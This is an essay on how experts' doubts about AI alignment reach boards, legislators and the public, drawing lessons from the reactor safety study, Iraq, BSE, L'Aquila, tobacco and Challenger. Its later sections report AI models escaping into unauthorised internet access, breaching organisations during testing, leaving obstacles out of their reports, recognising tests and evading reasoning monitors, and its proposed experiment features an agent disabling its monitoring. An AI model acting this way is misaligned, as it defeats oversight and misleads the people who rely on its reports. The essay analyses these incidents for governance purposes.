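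John's argument is also weaker for alignment than for climate change. Climate scientists who kept quiet about a messy detail would at least be protecting a conclusion that the evidence strongly supports. In alignment, nobody yet knows which conclusion to protect. The people deciding what to hold back would also often work for a company that wants to release the model, and they might sincerely believe that the public would misunderstand the details.

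In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill calls the aim of having more trust "misconceived". In her view, people would do better to trust those who deserve it and distrust those who don't. Experts should therefore be competent, honest and reliable, and give others evidence of this that they can judge for themselves.

O'Neill doesn't think that publishing everything achieves this. Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, quotes her 2002 warning that people who know all their words will become public "may massage the truth" or write evasively. A tester who expects journalists to read her notes may stop recording her worries. O'Neill therefore agrees with John that disclosure can backfire, but she doesn't think this justifies dishonesty. The British Academy's *Trust Trustworthiness Transparency* adds that material in the public domain is often no use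 to people who can't find, understand or assess it. For the 40 discarded runs, a short explanation and an outside reviewer who has checked the crash logs would help the legislator far more than a complete archive of messages.

On O'Neill's view, average trust is the wrong measure. Suppose readers of one style of report rate their trust in it at 5.0 out of 7 when the tests behind it are strong and 4.9 when they are weak, while readers of another style give ratings of 4.8 and 3.2. The first style has the higher average, but a board should prefer the second because its readers are much better at telling strong evidence from weak.

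### An experiment on alignment claims

Neither the Harvard event nor ControlAI's briefings compared a strong warning about AI with a hedged one. An experiment designed to settle the question would give people different reports on the same model, chosen at random. The invented agent could supply the wording:

| Version | What participants read |
|---|---|
| Verdict | "The risk from this agent is very low." |
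| Range | "The agent tried to disable its monitoring in 2 of 1,000 tests. The underlying rate is probably between 0.02% and 0.7%." |
| Range and vague caveat | The range, then "There is some uncertainty about this result." |
| Range and explained doubt | The range, then "The agent may have recognised the tests. If it did, we can't say how much worse it would behave in real use." |
| Range and disagreement | The range, then "Two of our five reviewers think these tests tell us very little, because the agent may have recognised them." |

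Comparing the third and fourth versions would show whether explaining an unlimited doubt reduces trust less than mentioning it vaguely. Comparing the fourth and fifth would show whether the same doubt reduces trust more when it is presented as a disagreement between experts.

To apply O'Neill's standard, the researchers would also vary the quality of the evidence. Half of the participants could read that an outside laboratory had designed the tests and found no sign that the agent recognised them as tests. The other half could read that the agent had often remarked on being tested. The best version would lead people to trust the result in the first case and doubt it in the second. A few weeks later, some participants would learn that the agent had deleted customer records, and everyone would rate the developer again.

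The study would have to be large. Detecting an effect of d = 0.2 four times out of five takes about 390 people in each group, and an effect of 0.1 takes nearly 1,600. Researchers could recruit that many members of the public but not that many company directors, so they might test all the versions on the public first and then the two most promising on directors. They should also vary the speaker, because people may distrust a developer that calls its own model safe but find it more believable when it admits that its tests are weak, since it has something to lose by saying so.

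## What happened when expert doubt was hidden or exaggerated

Public inquiries, court cases and the documents they uncovered provide the best evidence of what happens when a government or an industry misrepresents expert doubt for years. An experiment that follows its participants for a few weeks can't show this.

Five well-known cases involve three kinds of failure. In the American reactor safety study and the intelligence on Iraq's weapons, specialists' doubts got lost before the findings reached legislators and the public. Officials reassured people about mad cow disease and the earthquake risk in L'Aquila because they feared causing alarm. Tobacco and oil companies, which had money at stake, exaggerated the doubt.

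### The reactor safety study

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission began a study of how likely a serious accident was at a nuclear power plant. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed it. Stephen Hanauer, a senior adviser at the commission, backed the idea but wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?", according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

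The team had no accident record to work from. American reactors of this kind had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melting, which was only enough to rule out, with 95% confidence, a melt rate above about 1.5% a year. The team estimated a rate of one in 20,000 a year, about 300 times lower. It reached that figure by breaking accidents into chains of smaller failures and combining their probabilities, much as Carlsmith later did for AI.

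This works badly when one event can cause several failures. Ten safety studies of a model, for example, can all be wrong if they share a false assumption. In March 1975, a worker looking for air leaks with a candle set fire to cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and several safety systems failed at once. The operators improvised another way to cool the reactor. The failures gave critics a reason to think the study's estimate was too low, while the operators' improvisation gave defenders a reason to think it was too high.

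Most people read only the executive summary of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). The summary's main table put a person's yearly chance of dying in a motor vehicle accident at 1 in 4,000, by lightning at 1 in 2 million, and in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion. The table gave no range for the reactor figure. Notes under the graphs put the uncertainty in the probabilities at a factor of five either way, and a footnote said the graphs counted only deaths soon after an accident, not later cancers.

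The project itself softened the message in the summary it published as part of the study, and the NRC repeated "one in five billion" in its press release. The Environmental Protection Agency had feared that people would misuse the results, according to NRC notes of a meeting.

Congressman Morris Udall complained about the summary, and in 1977 the NRC appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis, including past critics and defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method but found that the technical report's error ranges were "greatly understated". They also thought the summary had a "generally soothing tone" and did too little to emphasise even those ranges. They couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, was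 more doubtful about the method than the others, and a footnote recorded his dissent.

On 18 January 1979 the NRC (1979) withdrew any past endorsement of the summary and said it did not regard the overall risk figure as reliable. It told staff to send out copies only with the Lewis review attached, a safeguard similar to the red warning that Kent's office printed on its tables.

The power industry's research institute thought the figures were probably pessimistic. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* argues that they could be too optimistic by a factor of less than four. That doesn't excuse the summary, because even a cautious figure can look far more precise than the evidence allows.

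Ten weeks after the withdrawal, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. According to an NRC history, the study had identified small leaks and operator error as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown, and both occurred at Three Mile Island. Six months before the accident, Lewis and his colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and rules didn't reflect those findings. The study was most useful as a guide to which accidents to prevent, but the summary had directed attention to a total that nobody could defend. When the NRC disowned the total, its staff became wary of the whole method, and a former official quoted in the history recalled "a chilling effect".

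### The intelligence on Iraq's weapons

In 2002 British and American intelligence agencies believed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but they had little direct evidence. Britain's Secret Intelligence Service had no agents with first-hand knowledge of the programmes, so most of its reports relied on inference. In March the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, called the evidence "sporadic and patchy".

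American intelligence agencies disagreed in writing about Iraq's weapons. The classified National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau didn't find the evidence for this compelling. The Energy Department, which employed the government's leading experts on uranium centrifuges, thought some aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were probably not for centrifuges. Air Force intelligence doubted that Iraq was building small drones mainly to deliver biological weapons.

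The public version appeared a few days later. It omitted the Air Force's dissent and many of the phrases that marked a statement as a judgement, such as "we judge". It mentioned that "some" specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but not that these included the Energy Department's specialists, who understood centrifuges best.

In Britain, Tony Blair published a dossier on Iraq's weapons on 24 September, a step the Intelligence and Security Committee (2003) called "unprecedented". That day he told the Commons the intelligence was "extensive, detailed and authoritative". According to the dossier, Iraq could deploy some of its weapons within 45 minutes of an order. The original report seems to have been about battlefield munitions, but the dossier didn't explain this, and the next day's *Sun* carried the headline "Brits 45 mins from doom".

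Intelligence officials drafted both documents while their governments were trying to win support for action against Iraq, and Blair's staff commented on drafts of the dossier. PBS (2004) reported that a committee under Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, later found "no evidence of deliberate distortion". But according to RFE/RL (2004), the committee called the loss of the Joint Intelligence Committee's warnings about the limits of the evidence a "serious weakness", and thought the dossier might have led readers to believe the intelligence was "fuller and firmer" than it was.

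The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003 and found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. Missing caveats were only part of the problem. Butler's committee also criticised the Secret Intelligence Service for relying too heavily on questionable informants, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (2004). The US presidential WMD Commission found that the agencies had told the president what they believed and "were simply wrong".

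Restoring every caveat would therefore not have produced the right answer, but it would have shown MPs and members of Congress which questions to ask. Conversely, as an openDemocracy commentary points out, some of the dossier's unqualified claims would have been questionable even if troops had found weapons.

### Mad cow disease

Vets identified a new brain disease in British cattle in 1986 and named it bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE). It resembled scrapie, which sheep had carried for more than two centuries without any sign of harming people. The government asked Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, to lead a working party on the risk. In February 1989 the working party reported that BSE was "most unlikely" to affect human health, but that if this was wrong, "the implications would be extremely serious". A few scientists, such as the microbiologist Richard Lacey, thought the danger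 was much greater.

Ministers and officials came to cite the report as proof that the risk was remote, although it was a provisional opinion based on very little evidence. In May 1990, after a cat had died of a similar disease, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger on camera. Successive chief medical officers also assured the public that beef was safe.

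These assurances depended on slaughterhouses properly removing the cattle organs most likely to carry infection, including the brain and spinal cord, which the government had banned from human food in November 1989. People seldom heard about this condition. The BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) found that some official statements failed to explain it, and so gave the impression that people couldn't catch BSE at all.

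The inquiry, led by Lord Phillips, also found that the government had not concealed the growing evidence that BSE behaved differently from scrapie. But the government hadn't told people that this evidence had changed how likely transmission to humans seemed. Someone could have read about every new finding and still have believed that the official view of the danger hadn't changed since 1989.

Ministers repeated what their departments told them and advisers worried about how their words would sound, but no single official rewrote the science. The Independent reports that the inquiry warned advisory committees not to water down an assessment of risk "out of anxiety not to cause public alarm", which it found had happened repeatedly. Many officials also believed their own message. The inquiry accepted that the government hadn't lied, because it believed the risk was remote, but concluded that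 the campaign of reassurance was a mistake.

On 20 March 1996 the health secretary told Parliament that BSE was the most likely cause of a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease in ten young people. The new form has killed 178 people in Britain. The BSE Inquiry names the earlier reassurance about BSE as a significant reason the public felt betrayed.

The reassurance may also have done more direct harm. The inquiry found that many people responsible for the precautions applied them less rigorously because they didn't believe BSE threatened human life. A slaughterhouse inspector who has heard for years that beef is safe has less reason to check that all the spinal cord has been removed.

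### The L'Aquila earthquake

From the beginning of 2009, hundreds of small tremors shook the area around L'Aquila, a city in central Italy. Seismologists knew that the area was among the most dangerous in the country and that an earthquake had destroyed much of the city in 1703. They also knew that a swarm of small tremors raises the chance of a large earthquake, but from such a low level that most swarms end without one. If the chance for a given day rose from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, for instance, an expert could truthfully say both that the danger was a hundred times greater and that there would almost certainly be no large earthquake that day.

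Meanwhile, a laboratory technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, was predicting earthquakes from radon gas, a method most seismologists considered unreliable. People were frightened. Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's civil protection agency, called a meeting of the national commission on major risks in L'Aquila for 31 March. In a phone call that investigators recorded, he described the meeting to a local official as a "media operation" to calm the public.

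At the meeting, which lasted about an hour, the seismologist Enzo Boschi said that a repeat of the 1703 earthquake was unlikely in the short term but that nobody could rule it out. Television viewers instead heard from Bernardo De Bernardinis, Bertolaso's deputy, who had told an interviewer shortly before the meeting that scientists saw no danger because the tremors were releasing energy. When the interviewer asked whether people should have a glass of wine, he said yes and recommended a Montepulciano.

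Seismologists reject the idea that small tremors make a large earthquake less likely, because small tremors release too little energy. Each increase of one in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so about 2,800 tremors of magnitude 4 would release as much energy as one earthquake of magnitude 6.3. A hundred such tremors would release less than 4% of that energy.

An earthquake of that size struck in the early hours of 6 April and killed 309 people. Relatives testified that their families had always spent the night outdoors after strong tremors like those of the previous evening, but that some of the dead had stayed in bed this time because of what officials had said.

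In October 2012 a court found De Bernardinis and six experts who had attended the meeting guilty of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years. The prosecution had argued that the seven assessed the risk superficially and misled the public, but many scientists took the verdict as punishment for failing to predict an earthquake. In 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six experts, held De Bernardinis alone responsible for the reassurance, and reduced his sentence to two years. Italy's highest court confirmed both decisions in 2015.

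The experts escaped prison, but only after a trial and two appeals over a message that an official had given on television before they met. Advisers can protect themselves by publishing their own statement immediately. In L'Aquila, it would have been enough to say in one sentence that a large earthquake was unlikely that week but more likely than usual, so anyone in an old building should decide in advance where to go after a strong tremor.

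### Tobacco and fossil fuels

In 1950, studies in Britain and the United States found that smokers were much more likely than non-smokers to get lung cancer. Scientists disputed for some years whether smoking was the cause, but most of the tobacco industry's own experts were convinced early on. In 1958, three British tobacco scientists toured American laboratories, including the industry's, and reported that all but one of the people they had met believed that smoking causes lung cancer.

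In January 1954 the main American tobacco companies ran an advertisement to smokers in more than 400 newspapers, claiming that there was no proof that cigarettes were a cause of lung cancer and that the authorities disagreed about what caused it. They promised to pay for research. The public relations firm Hill & Knowlton had helped plan the campaign. In a 1969 memo describing the approach, an executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote, "Doubt is our product."

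The companies kept this up for decades after the US Surgeon General declared in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer. In 2006 a federal judge found that they had deceived the public for half a century. In 2017 they began publishing the corrective advertisements that the courts had ordered.

Oil companies did something similar, and their claims were more plausible because parts of climate science really were uncertain. Exxon's scientists had projected the warming from carbon dioxide since the late 1970s, and most of their projections have proved accurate. In 1995 scientific advisers to the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group, wrote in a draft that the basic science of the greenhouse effect "cannot be denied". Mobil nevertheless told newspaper readers in 1997 that the science was "too uncertain to mandate a plan of action". The following year a group convened by the American Petroleum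 Institute drew up a plan whose first measure of success was that average citizens would recognise "uncertainties in climate science".

Scientists didn't know how much the planet would warm. Their usual range for a doubling of carbon dioxide was wide, 1.5 to 4.5 °C, but even the low end meant warming. The campaigns encouraged people to treat this uncertainty as doubt about whether the planet would warm at all.

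The United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol on emissions in 2001. Senators had already voted 95–0 in 1997, largely for economic reasons, against any treaty that exempted developing countries, so it is hard to say how much the campaigns influenced the rejection. ExxonMobil denies that it misled the public.

A company with a financial interest in doubt may still be right, so the interest alone proves nothing. The evidence against the tobacco companies was that their public statements contradicted what their own scientists believed in private. A regulator could make the same comparison for AI by asking to see a developer's internal risk assessments alongside its lobbying papers. If the company tells legislators that loss of control is science fiction while its own staff plan for it, she will learn more from comparing the documents than from reading either alone.

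### How far the comparison with alignment goes

The reactor study is the closest of the five to alignment. Its team had to estimate the chance of a disaster that had never happened, in a system too complicated to analyse completely, and relied on expert judgement where data ran out. In 1975 the NRC told the public that the risk was "very low" compared with other risks, and Anthropic uses the same words for the risk from misalignment. Anthropic gives no figure like the NRC's one in five billion, so it claims less precision. But a board that reads only a system card's summary could miss doubts that matter as much as the reactor study's error ranges.

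Each failure could recur with AI, though none of the cases fits exactly.

| Failure | How it could happen with AI | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt lost on the way up | A tester writes that the model may have recognised the tests, but the board's two-page briefing gives only the pass rate | A valve doesn't behave differently because an engineer is testing it, and reactors of one design run for decades, while a developer may replace a model within months |
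| Reassurance to prevent alarm | A minister calls a model safe, without adding that this depends on monitoring that nobody outside the company has checked | Patients eventually proved the officials wrong about BSE, but nobody may notice if a model is slowly changing what its users want |
| Doubt amplified by an interested party | A developer whose own staff expect serious misbehaviour asks legislators to wait for proof | Research had settled whether smoking causes cancer, but nobody has settled how hard alignment is |

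The last difference matters most in political argument. Campaigners can fairly accuse a tobacco company of manufacturing doubt because the evidence against smoking was overwhelming. In alignment, Jan Leike and Evan Hubinger disagree about how much we can conclude from today's well-behaved models, and both have reasons. Anyone who compares either of them to the tobacco industry is assuming an answer to the question the two disagree about.

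Doubt about AI safety also doesn't favour one side as reliably as doubt about cigarettes did. Cigarette companies could keep selling while people thought the harm unproven. A developer that has to show a model is safe before releasing it has a reason to play down doubt, because doubt keeps the model off the market. If a regulator has to show that the model is dangerous, the developer benefits from exaggerating the doubt. A legislator who knows where the burden of proof lies can therefore guess which distortion to look for. She should also allow for the possibility that developers exaggerate the danger itself, as some critics think they do, to make their products seem powerful or to win rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

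Finding independent reviewers is another difficulty. Lewis's reviewers came from universities, national laboratories, a government agency and the industry's research institute, and he wrote that the commissioners never tried to influence them. But many of the people best qualified to review a frontier model work for its developer or a competitor, and outsiders see only what the company shows them. The nearest precedent is BSE, where one ministry was responsible for both farmers' prosperity and much of food safety. Britain separated these roles in 2000 by setting up the Food Standards Agency. A government can't do this as easily for AI when the expertise and the unreleased models are inside private companies.

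### The cases nobody investigated

All five cases are famous because something went wrong or somebody was caught. If the tremors at L'Aquila had died away, as most swarms do, hardly anyone would remember the remark about wine. Officials have probably given bad reassurances about many other swarms without consequence.

Inquiries into disasters can show how a particular message was distorted, and often how that affected the people who relied on it, but not how often concealment leads to disaster or how often openness prevents it. Suppose officials hide their doubts about 1,000 risks and admit them about another 1,000, and 10 in each group end in disaster. Inquiries into the first 10 disasters would uncover the hidden doubts and might well blame the concealment, even though openness had made no difference to the number of disasters. The 990 cases in each group that ended without disaster would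 leave no inquiry report.

Failures can also happen when experts state their doubts openly. Before the *Challenger* launch in 1986, engineers told their managers that cold weather might make the space shuttle unsafe, and the managers went ahead. Successes that followed open doubt get less attention. Jonathan Birch's team graded its uncertainty about whether crabs can feel pain, and Parliament gave crabs legal protection. President Obama heard estimates of the probability that bin Laden was in the compound ranging from 30% to 95%, and the raid succeeded. Neither case shows that openness caused the good result, just as the L'Aquila interview doesn't show that reassurance usually leads to deaths.

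Another weakness of inquiries is hindsight. Doubts that turned out to be justified stand out in the files more than equally reasonable doubts that came to nothing. The Lewis review is the exception here. It was finished six months before the Three Mile Island accident, so its criticism of the error ranges was based on the poor methods and couldn't have been influenced by the accident.

Researchers could collect fairer evidence on AI by choosing which cases to study before the outcomes are known. They could take every system card published in a given year, list the doubts that appear in the body but not in the summary, and then record which models later caused serious incidents and which caused none.

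## Do decision-makers act on warnings they understand?

An inquiry into a disaster can show that officials never passed on an honest warning, but not that the warning would have changed anyone's decision. Every approach to communicating uncertainty about alignment depends on honest warnings changing decisions. A company can read a careful probability, a joint assessment or a safety case, understand it fully and release the model anyway. Wei Dai openly assumes that leaders hold back a system when they recognise a serious problem with it. ControlAI's briefings show that many lawmakers will sign a statement about extinction, but signing requires very little of them.

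Going ahead after a warning isn't always a mistake. A minister who understands that a system carries a 1% risk of serious harm may reasonably think its benefits are worth the risk. It is more useful to ask whether different evidence would have changed her decision, and researchers can test that on officials.

### How officials read evidence

In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) surveyed 400 people at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices, and analysed the answers of 378. About a fifth of the 400 were policymakers, mainly programme officers and mid-level ministry staff. The rest were aid agency staff and researchers.

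Participants considered invented programmes, such as one that pays poor families to keep their children in school. They guessed how much each programme would raise enrolment, and spread probabilities over the possible results to show how sure they were. They then saw the results of two made-up studies, including one result two percentage points above or below their guess, and gave their probabilities again. Vivalt and Coville also varied the width of the confidence intervals.

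The key measure, k, is how far someone moves towards the new evidence:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (new evidence − old estimate)

Someone who expected a gain of 2 points, saw evidence for a gain of 4 and settled on 3 has moved halfway towards the evidence, so her k is 0.5. A careful reasoner's k depends on how sure she was beforehand and how precise the evidence is, but not on whether the news is good.

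In practice, people moved further in response to good news, by about 0.17 on this scale. Many answers were erratic, which weakens this finding. Only 55% of the k values fell between 0 and 1, where they should be, and among those the difference shrank to 0.08 and was no longer statistically significant. People also seemed to pay too little attention to the width of the confidence intervals, but this result was significant in only one of three analyses.

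If both habits are real, their effects add up. Vivalt and Coville simulated someone with typical biases who reads six studies of a programme. That person would expect a gain of 4.5 points, while a careful reader would expect 4.1, and the range they consider likely would be 31% too narrow. The policymakers also started out more optimistic and more certain than the researchers, although they knew less about the programmes.

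An invented example shows how this could mislead a board. One AI agent tried to disable its monitoring in none of 100 test runs, and another tried in 20 of 10,000. The first agent's true rate could be as high as 3.6%, while the second's is probably between 0.12% and 0.31%. A director who likes good news and ignores precision will choose the first agent because it has no recorded attempts, even though it has been tested too little.

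Not everyone gives good news more weight than bad. *Belief updating*, an experiment on purely financial decisions, found no such bias on average. The Living Library's *How people update beliefs about climate change* summarises a study in which people who strongly believed in man-made climate change responded more to bad news. If people respond to news about AI in the same way, a worried legislator and a relaxed one could disagree more after reading the same mixed report.

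### What helps officials use evidence

Presentation makes some difference. In a follow-up by Vivalt and Coville, 877 online workers (not officials) could spend tokens on study results that would help them win a prize. More precise results were worth more. This is what they offered for the most and least precise ones:

| What buyers knew about the study | Most precise | Least precise | Difference |
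|---|---|---|---|
| What a careful reasoner would have paid | 39.8 | 4.9 | 34.9 |
| Its 95% confidence interval | 22.4 | 17.4 | 5.0 |
| Its sample size | 25.9 | 14.6 | 11.3 |

Showing people sample sizes roughly doubled their sensitivity to precision, though it was still far too low. The workers also paid more for a 99% confidence interval than for a 95% interval containing the same information, probably because many of them didn't know what the intervals meant. A director may therefore learn more from "none in 100 runs" than from "0% to 3.6%", and an adviser can easily give both.

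Other researchers have tried to correct how officials reason. Banuri and colleagues (2019) found that development professionals misread figures more often when the subject was politically charged, and that discussing the figures with colleagues helped. Mehmood and colleagues (2021) trained policymakers in statistics. Toma and Bell (2023) gave them decision aids, such as a side-by-side display of two programmes. Nellis and colleagues (2019) compared the effect of a summary of many studies with the effect of single studies. Vivalt and Coville report that all these approaches had some success.

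Two experiments measured what people decided, which can stay the same even when they understand a warning better. In one part of Vivalt and Coville's survey, 308 people divided a small sum of real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choice. People who saw wide confidence intervals around the results for cash transfers gave that programme 8.4 percentage points less and gave research 5.7 points more. An adviser on alignment would hope for roughly this shift from a doubtful option towards research.

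In the other experiment, Hjort and colleagues (2021) told Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This raised the share of municipalities that sent such letters by 10 percentage points.

But the people dividing the money gave up nothing by being cautious, and the letters cost the mayors little and brought in revenue. A company that acts on a warning about an AI model has to give up income and perhaps its lead over a rival. No official in these experiments faced a choice like that.

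### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber rings, called O-rings, were supposed to seal the joint, but rubber stiffens in the cold.

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned the afternoon before the launch that the temperature at liftoff might be about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F. They told NASA managers about their concerns in a first conference call. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of the shuttle project office at NASA's Marshall centre, understood them to be recommending a delay. His boss, Stanley Reinartz, heard only "some questions and issues". Reinartz told Marshall's director about the concerns that evening, but decided not to take them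 to the shuttle programme manager at NASA's Johnson centre.

In a longer call that evening, Thiokol formally advised against launching below 53°F. NASA managers challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's staff left the call to discuss it. According to testimony before the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, they returned after about half an hour, said the temperature data were "inconclusive" and recommended a launch. The engineers had not changed their minds. The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger* reports that one of them, Bob Ebeling, beat his hands on the dashboard of his car and said that everyone was going to die.

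People inside NASA also disagreed about how dangerous any shuttle flight was. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates of risk and managers the lower ones. A risk of 1 in 100,000 would mean losing about one shuttle in 270 years of daily launches.

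The flight record couldn't settle the matter. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. If the risk was 1 in 100, there was still a 79% chance of such a record, so a manager could look back on 24 successes and feel reassured by evidence that fitted both estimates. (The shuttle eventually flew 135 times and two were lost, about 1 in 68.)

### Poor charts or bad incentives

The statistician Edward Tufte has argued that the engineers' charts obscured their best evidence. The full flight record shows that temperature mattered, since all four launches below 65°F had damaged O-rings, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. But the discussion concentrated on the flights with damage, and some of those were in warm weather, so temperature didn't seem to matter much without the undamaged flights for comparison. In 1989, three statisticians used the flight record to estimate that a joint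 had at least a 13% chance of failing catastrophically at 31°F, but nobody had given the managers a figure like that before the launch.

The warning was already clear enough to stop the launch, though a good chart might have made it much harder to call the evidence "inconclusive". George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said during the call that he wouldn't recommend launching over Thiokol's objections, and Reinartz told the Presidential Commission that he took this as a clear commitment. Thiokol's managers therefore only had to keep objecting. The commission concluded that they gave way to please a major customer.

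They could do so because the usual burden of proof had been reversed. NASA normally expected a contractor to show that its equipment was ready to fly, but that night the engineers had to prove that it wasn't. If the company had had to show that the launch was safe, inconclusive evidence would have meant waiting.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan offers another explanation, that people at NASA had gradually come to see damaged O-rings as normal. In 1985, Marshall's booster manager formally restricted launches because of the damage, then waived the restriction for six flights in a row, with each safe return making the next waiver easier to justify.

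*Challenger* is a less clear example of leaders ignoring a warning than it first appears. The most senior officials never received the warning. The Presidential Commission thought it "highly unlikely" that they would have launched if they had known everything, though it reached that view after the disaster. The managers who did hear the warning heard a weak version of it and had a schedule to keep. Better charts would have helped strengthen the warning, and a rule that unresolved objections go straight to the top would have helped counter the schedule pressure.

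### What the laboratories did in 2026

AI companies faced several warnings in 2026 and acted on some of them. In August OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for slowing down: the attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have "Critical" hacking ability on the company's own scale.

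The second reason is a warning about harm that hadn't happened yet. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, which means the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The warning led OpenAI to strengthen the model's safeguards, but the company still began releasing Astra two days later.

On 20 September another OpenAI model, still in training, gained internet access it wasn't supposed to have. The company stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It had teams of AI agents look for ways out, repaired the weaknesses they found and resumed training on 1 October without internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that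 two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

The clearest case of a company acting on an alignment test also came in September, when OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model wasn't good enough at staying within what users had authorised or at telling them what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). No customer had used the model, and holding it back left a gap in OpenAI's products during a close race with Anthropic.

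The gap lasted nearly two months. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, a few days before Anthropic's stock market debut. According to its system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning.

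That looks awkward, because OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 partly over how it reported its work. But the comparison is with GPT-6, so GPT-6.2 may still be much better than GPT-6.1. The quoted results don't show what standard GPT-6.1 failed and GPT-6.2 met, so a director would have to ask whether OpenAI had fixed the problem or lowered the standard.

### Promises and politics

Anthropic also acted after its models breached three organisations during testing. In August it reported that it had stopped some outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the company also delayed a stage of pretraining, the first phase of building a model, to strengthen security.

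But in February the company had weakened its promise about future warnings. Its new Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the commitment to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In November a spokesperson told Axios that the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", which is weaker than the earlier commitment.

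Anthropic has a reasonable defence. If a careful company stops and a careless one doesn't, the careless one takes the lead. A promise that the company wouldn't keep under pressure would also mislead regulators who relied on it. But after the change, a director who is convinced that the safeguards are inadequate can carry on and still comply with the policy.

In late September, as AI executives urged caution, President Trump said he would never "stifle" AI and that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". His remarks don't show whether he misunderstood the warnings, disbelieved them or thought that falling behind China would be worse. An adviser would have to know which, because a clearer explanation would help only if Trump had misunderstood. If he disbelieved the warnings, he would need better evidence, and if he was more worried about China, perhaps an agreement with China.

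### When the people who understand carry on

The best test of whether understanding leads to action is inside the AI companies, where people know the most. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They say many employees no longer believe the most powerful unreleased models can be released safely. Some think the companies should stop training new ones, and some fear that executives will put profits first. Anonymous sources who choose to talk to a journalist may be more worried than their colleagues, so we can't tell from the article how common these views are.

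Some of the leaders say similar things in public. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limiting the most powerful systems until there are reliable ways to control them. Sam Altman called the proposal the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. Exame points out that it doesn't commit the companies to stopping, and that neither has announced a general halt to releases. On 23 November OpenAI began offering a new version of GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday conversation, though this is not one of the unreleased systems that worry employees.

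Greed could explain this, but so could competition between people who are sincerely afraid. Suppose the head of a company thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20% if every company carries on, 19% if only hers stops, and 5% if all of them stop. She may decide that a one-point reduction isn't worth losing the company, and still strongly want all of them to stop. Explaining the 20% more clearly wouldn't change her decision, because she already believes it. She needs some assurance that her competitors will stop too.

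Some legislators responded at once to the Axios report on AI employees' warnings. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wanted the public to hear from the employees directly, and Senator Brian Schatz, who called it "absolutely indefensible" to leave action until next year. Both men made statements rather than cast votes, and their party was already critical of the companies.

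### Failures people have seen and failures they predict

Most of the pauses of 2026 followed something that had already gone wrong. These failures were dated and documented, and they often had victims. OpenAI, for example, has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The responses were also short: two weeks, 11 days and a gap of nearly two months. They show that a company will accept a short delay after a failure it can't deny, but they are little evidence of whether it would accept a delay of years because its specialists argue that a future model will deceive everyone who monitors it.

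OpenAI's response to Astra's hacking ability is a partial exception. The company had defined "Critical" in advance and decided that a model at that level would need stronger safeguards. When the tests suggested that Astra had reached it, nobody had to win an argument about hypothetical attacks first. Advisers could try the same for alignment by getting a board to agree beforehand which result would stop a release. Anthropic's change of policy shows the weakness of this approach, since a company can change a rule it set for itself. A regulator or a contract with customers could make that harder.

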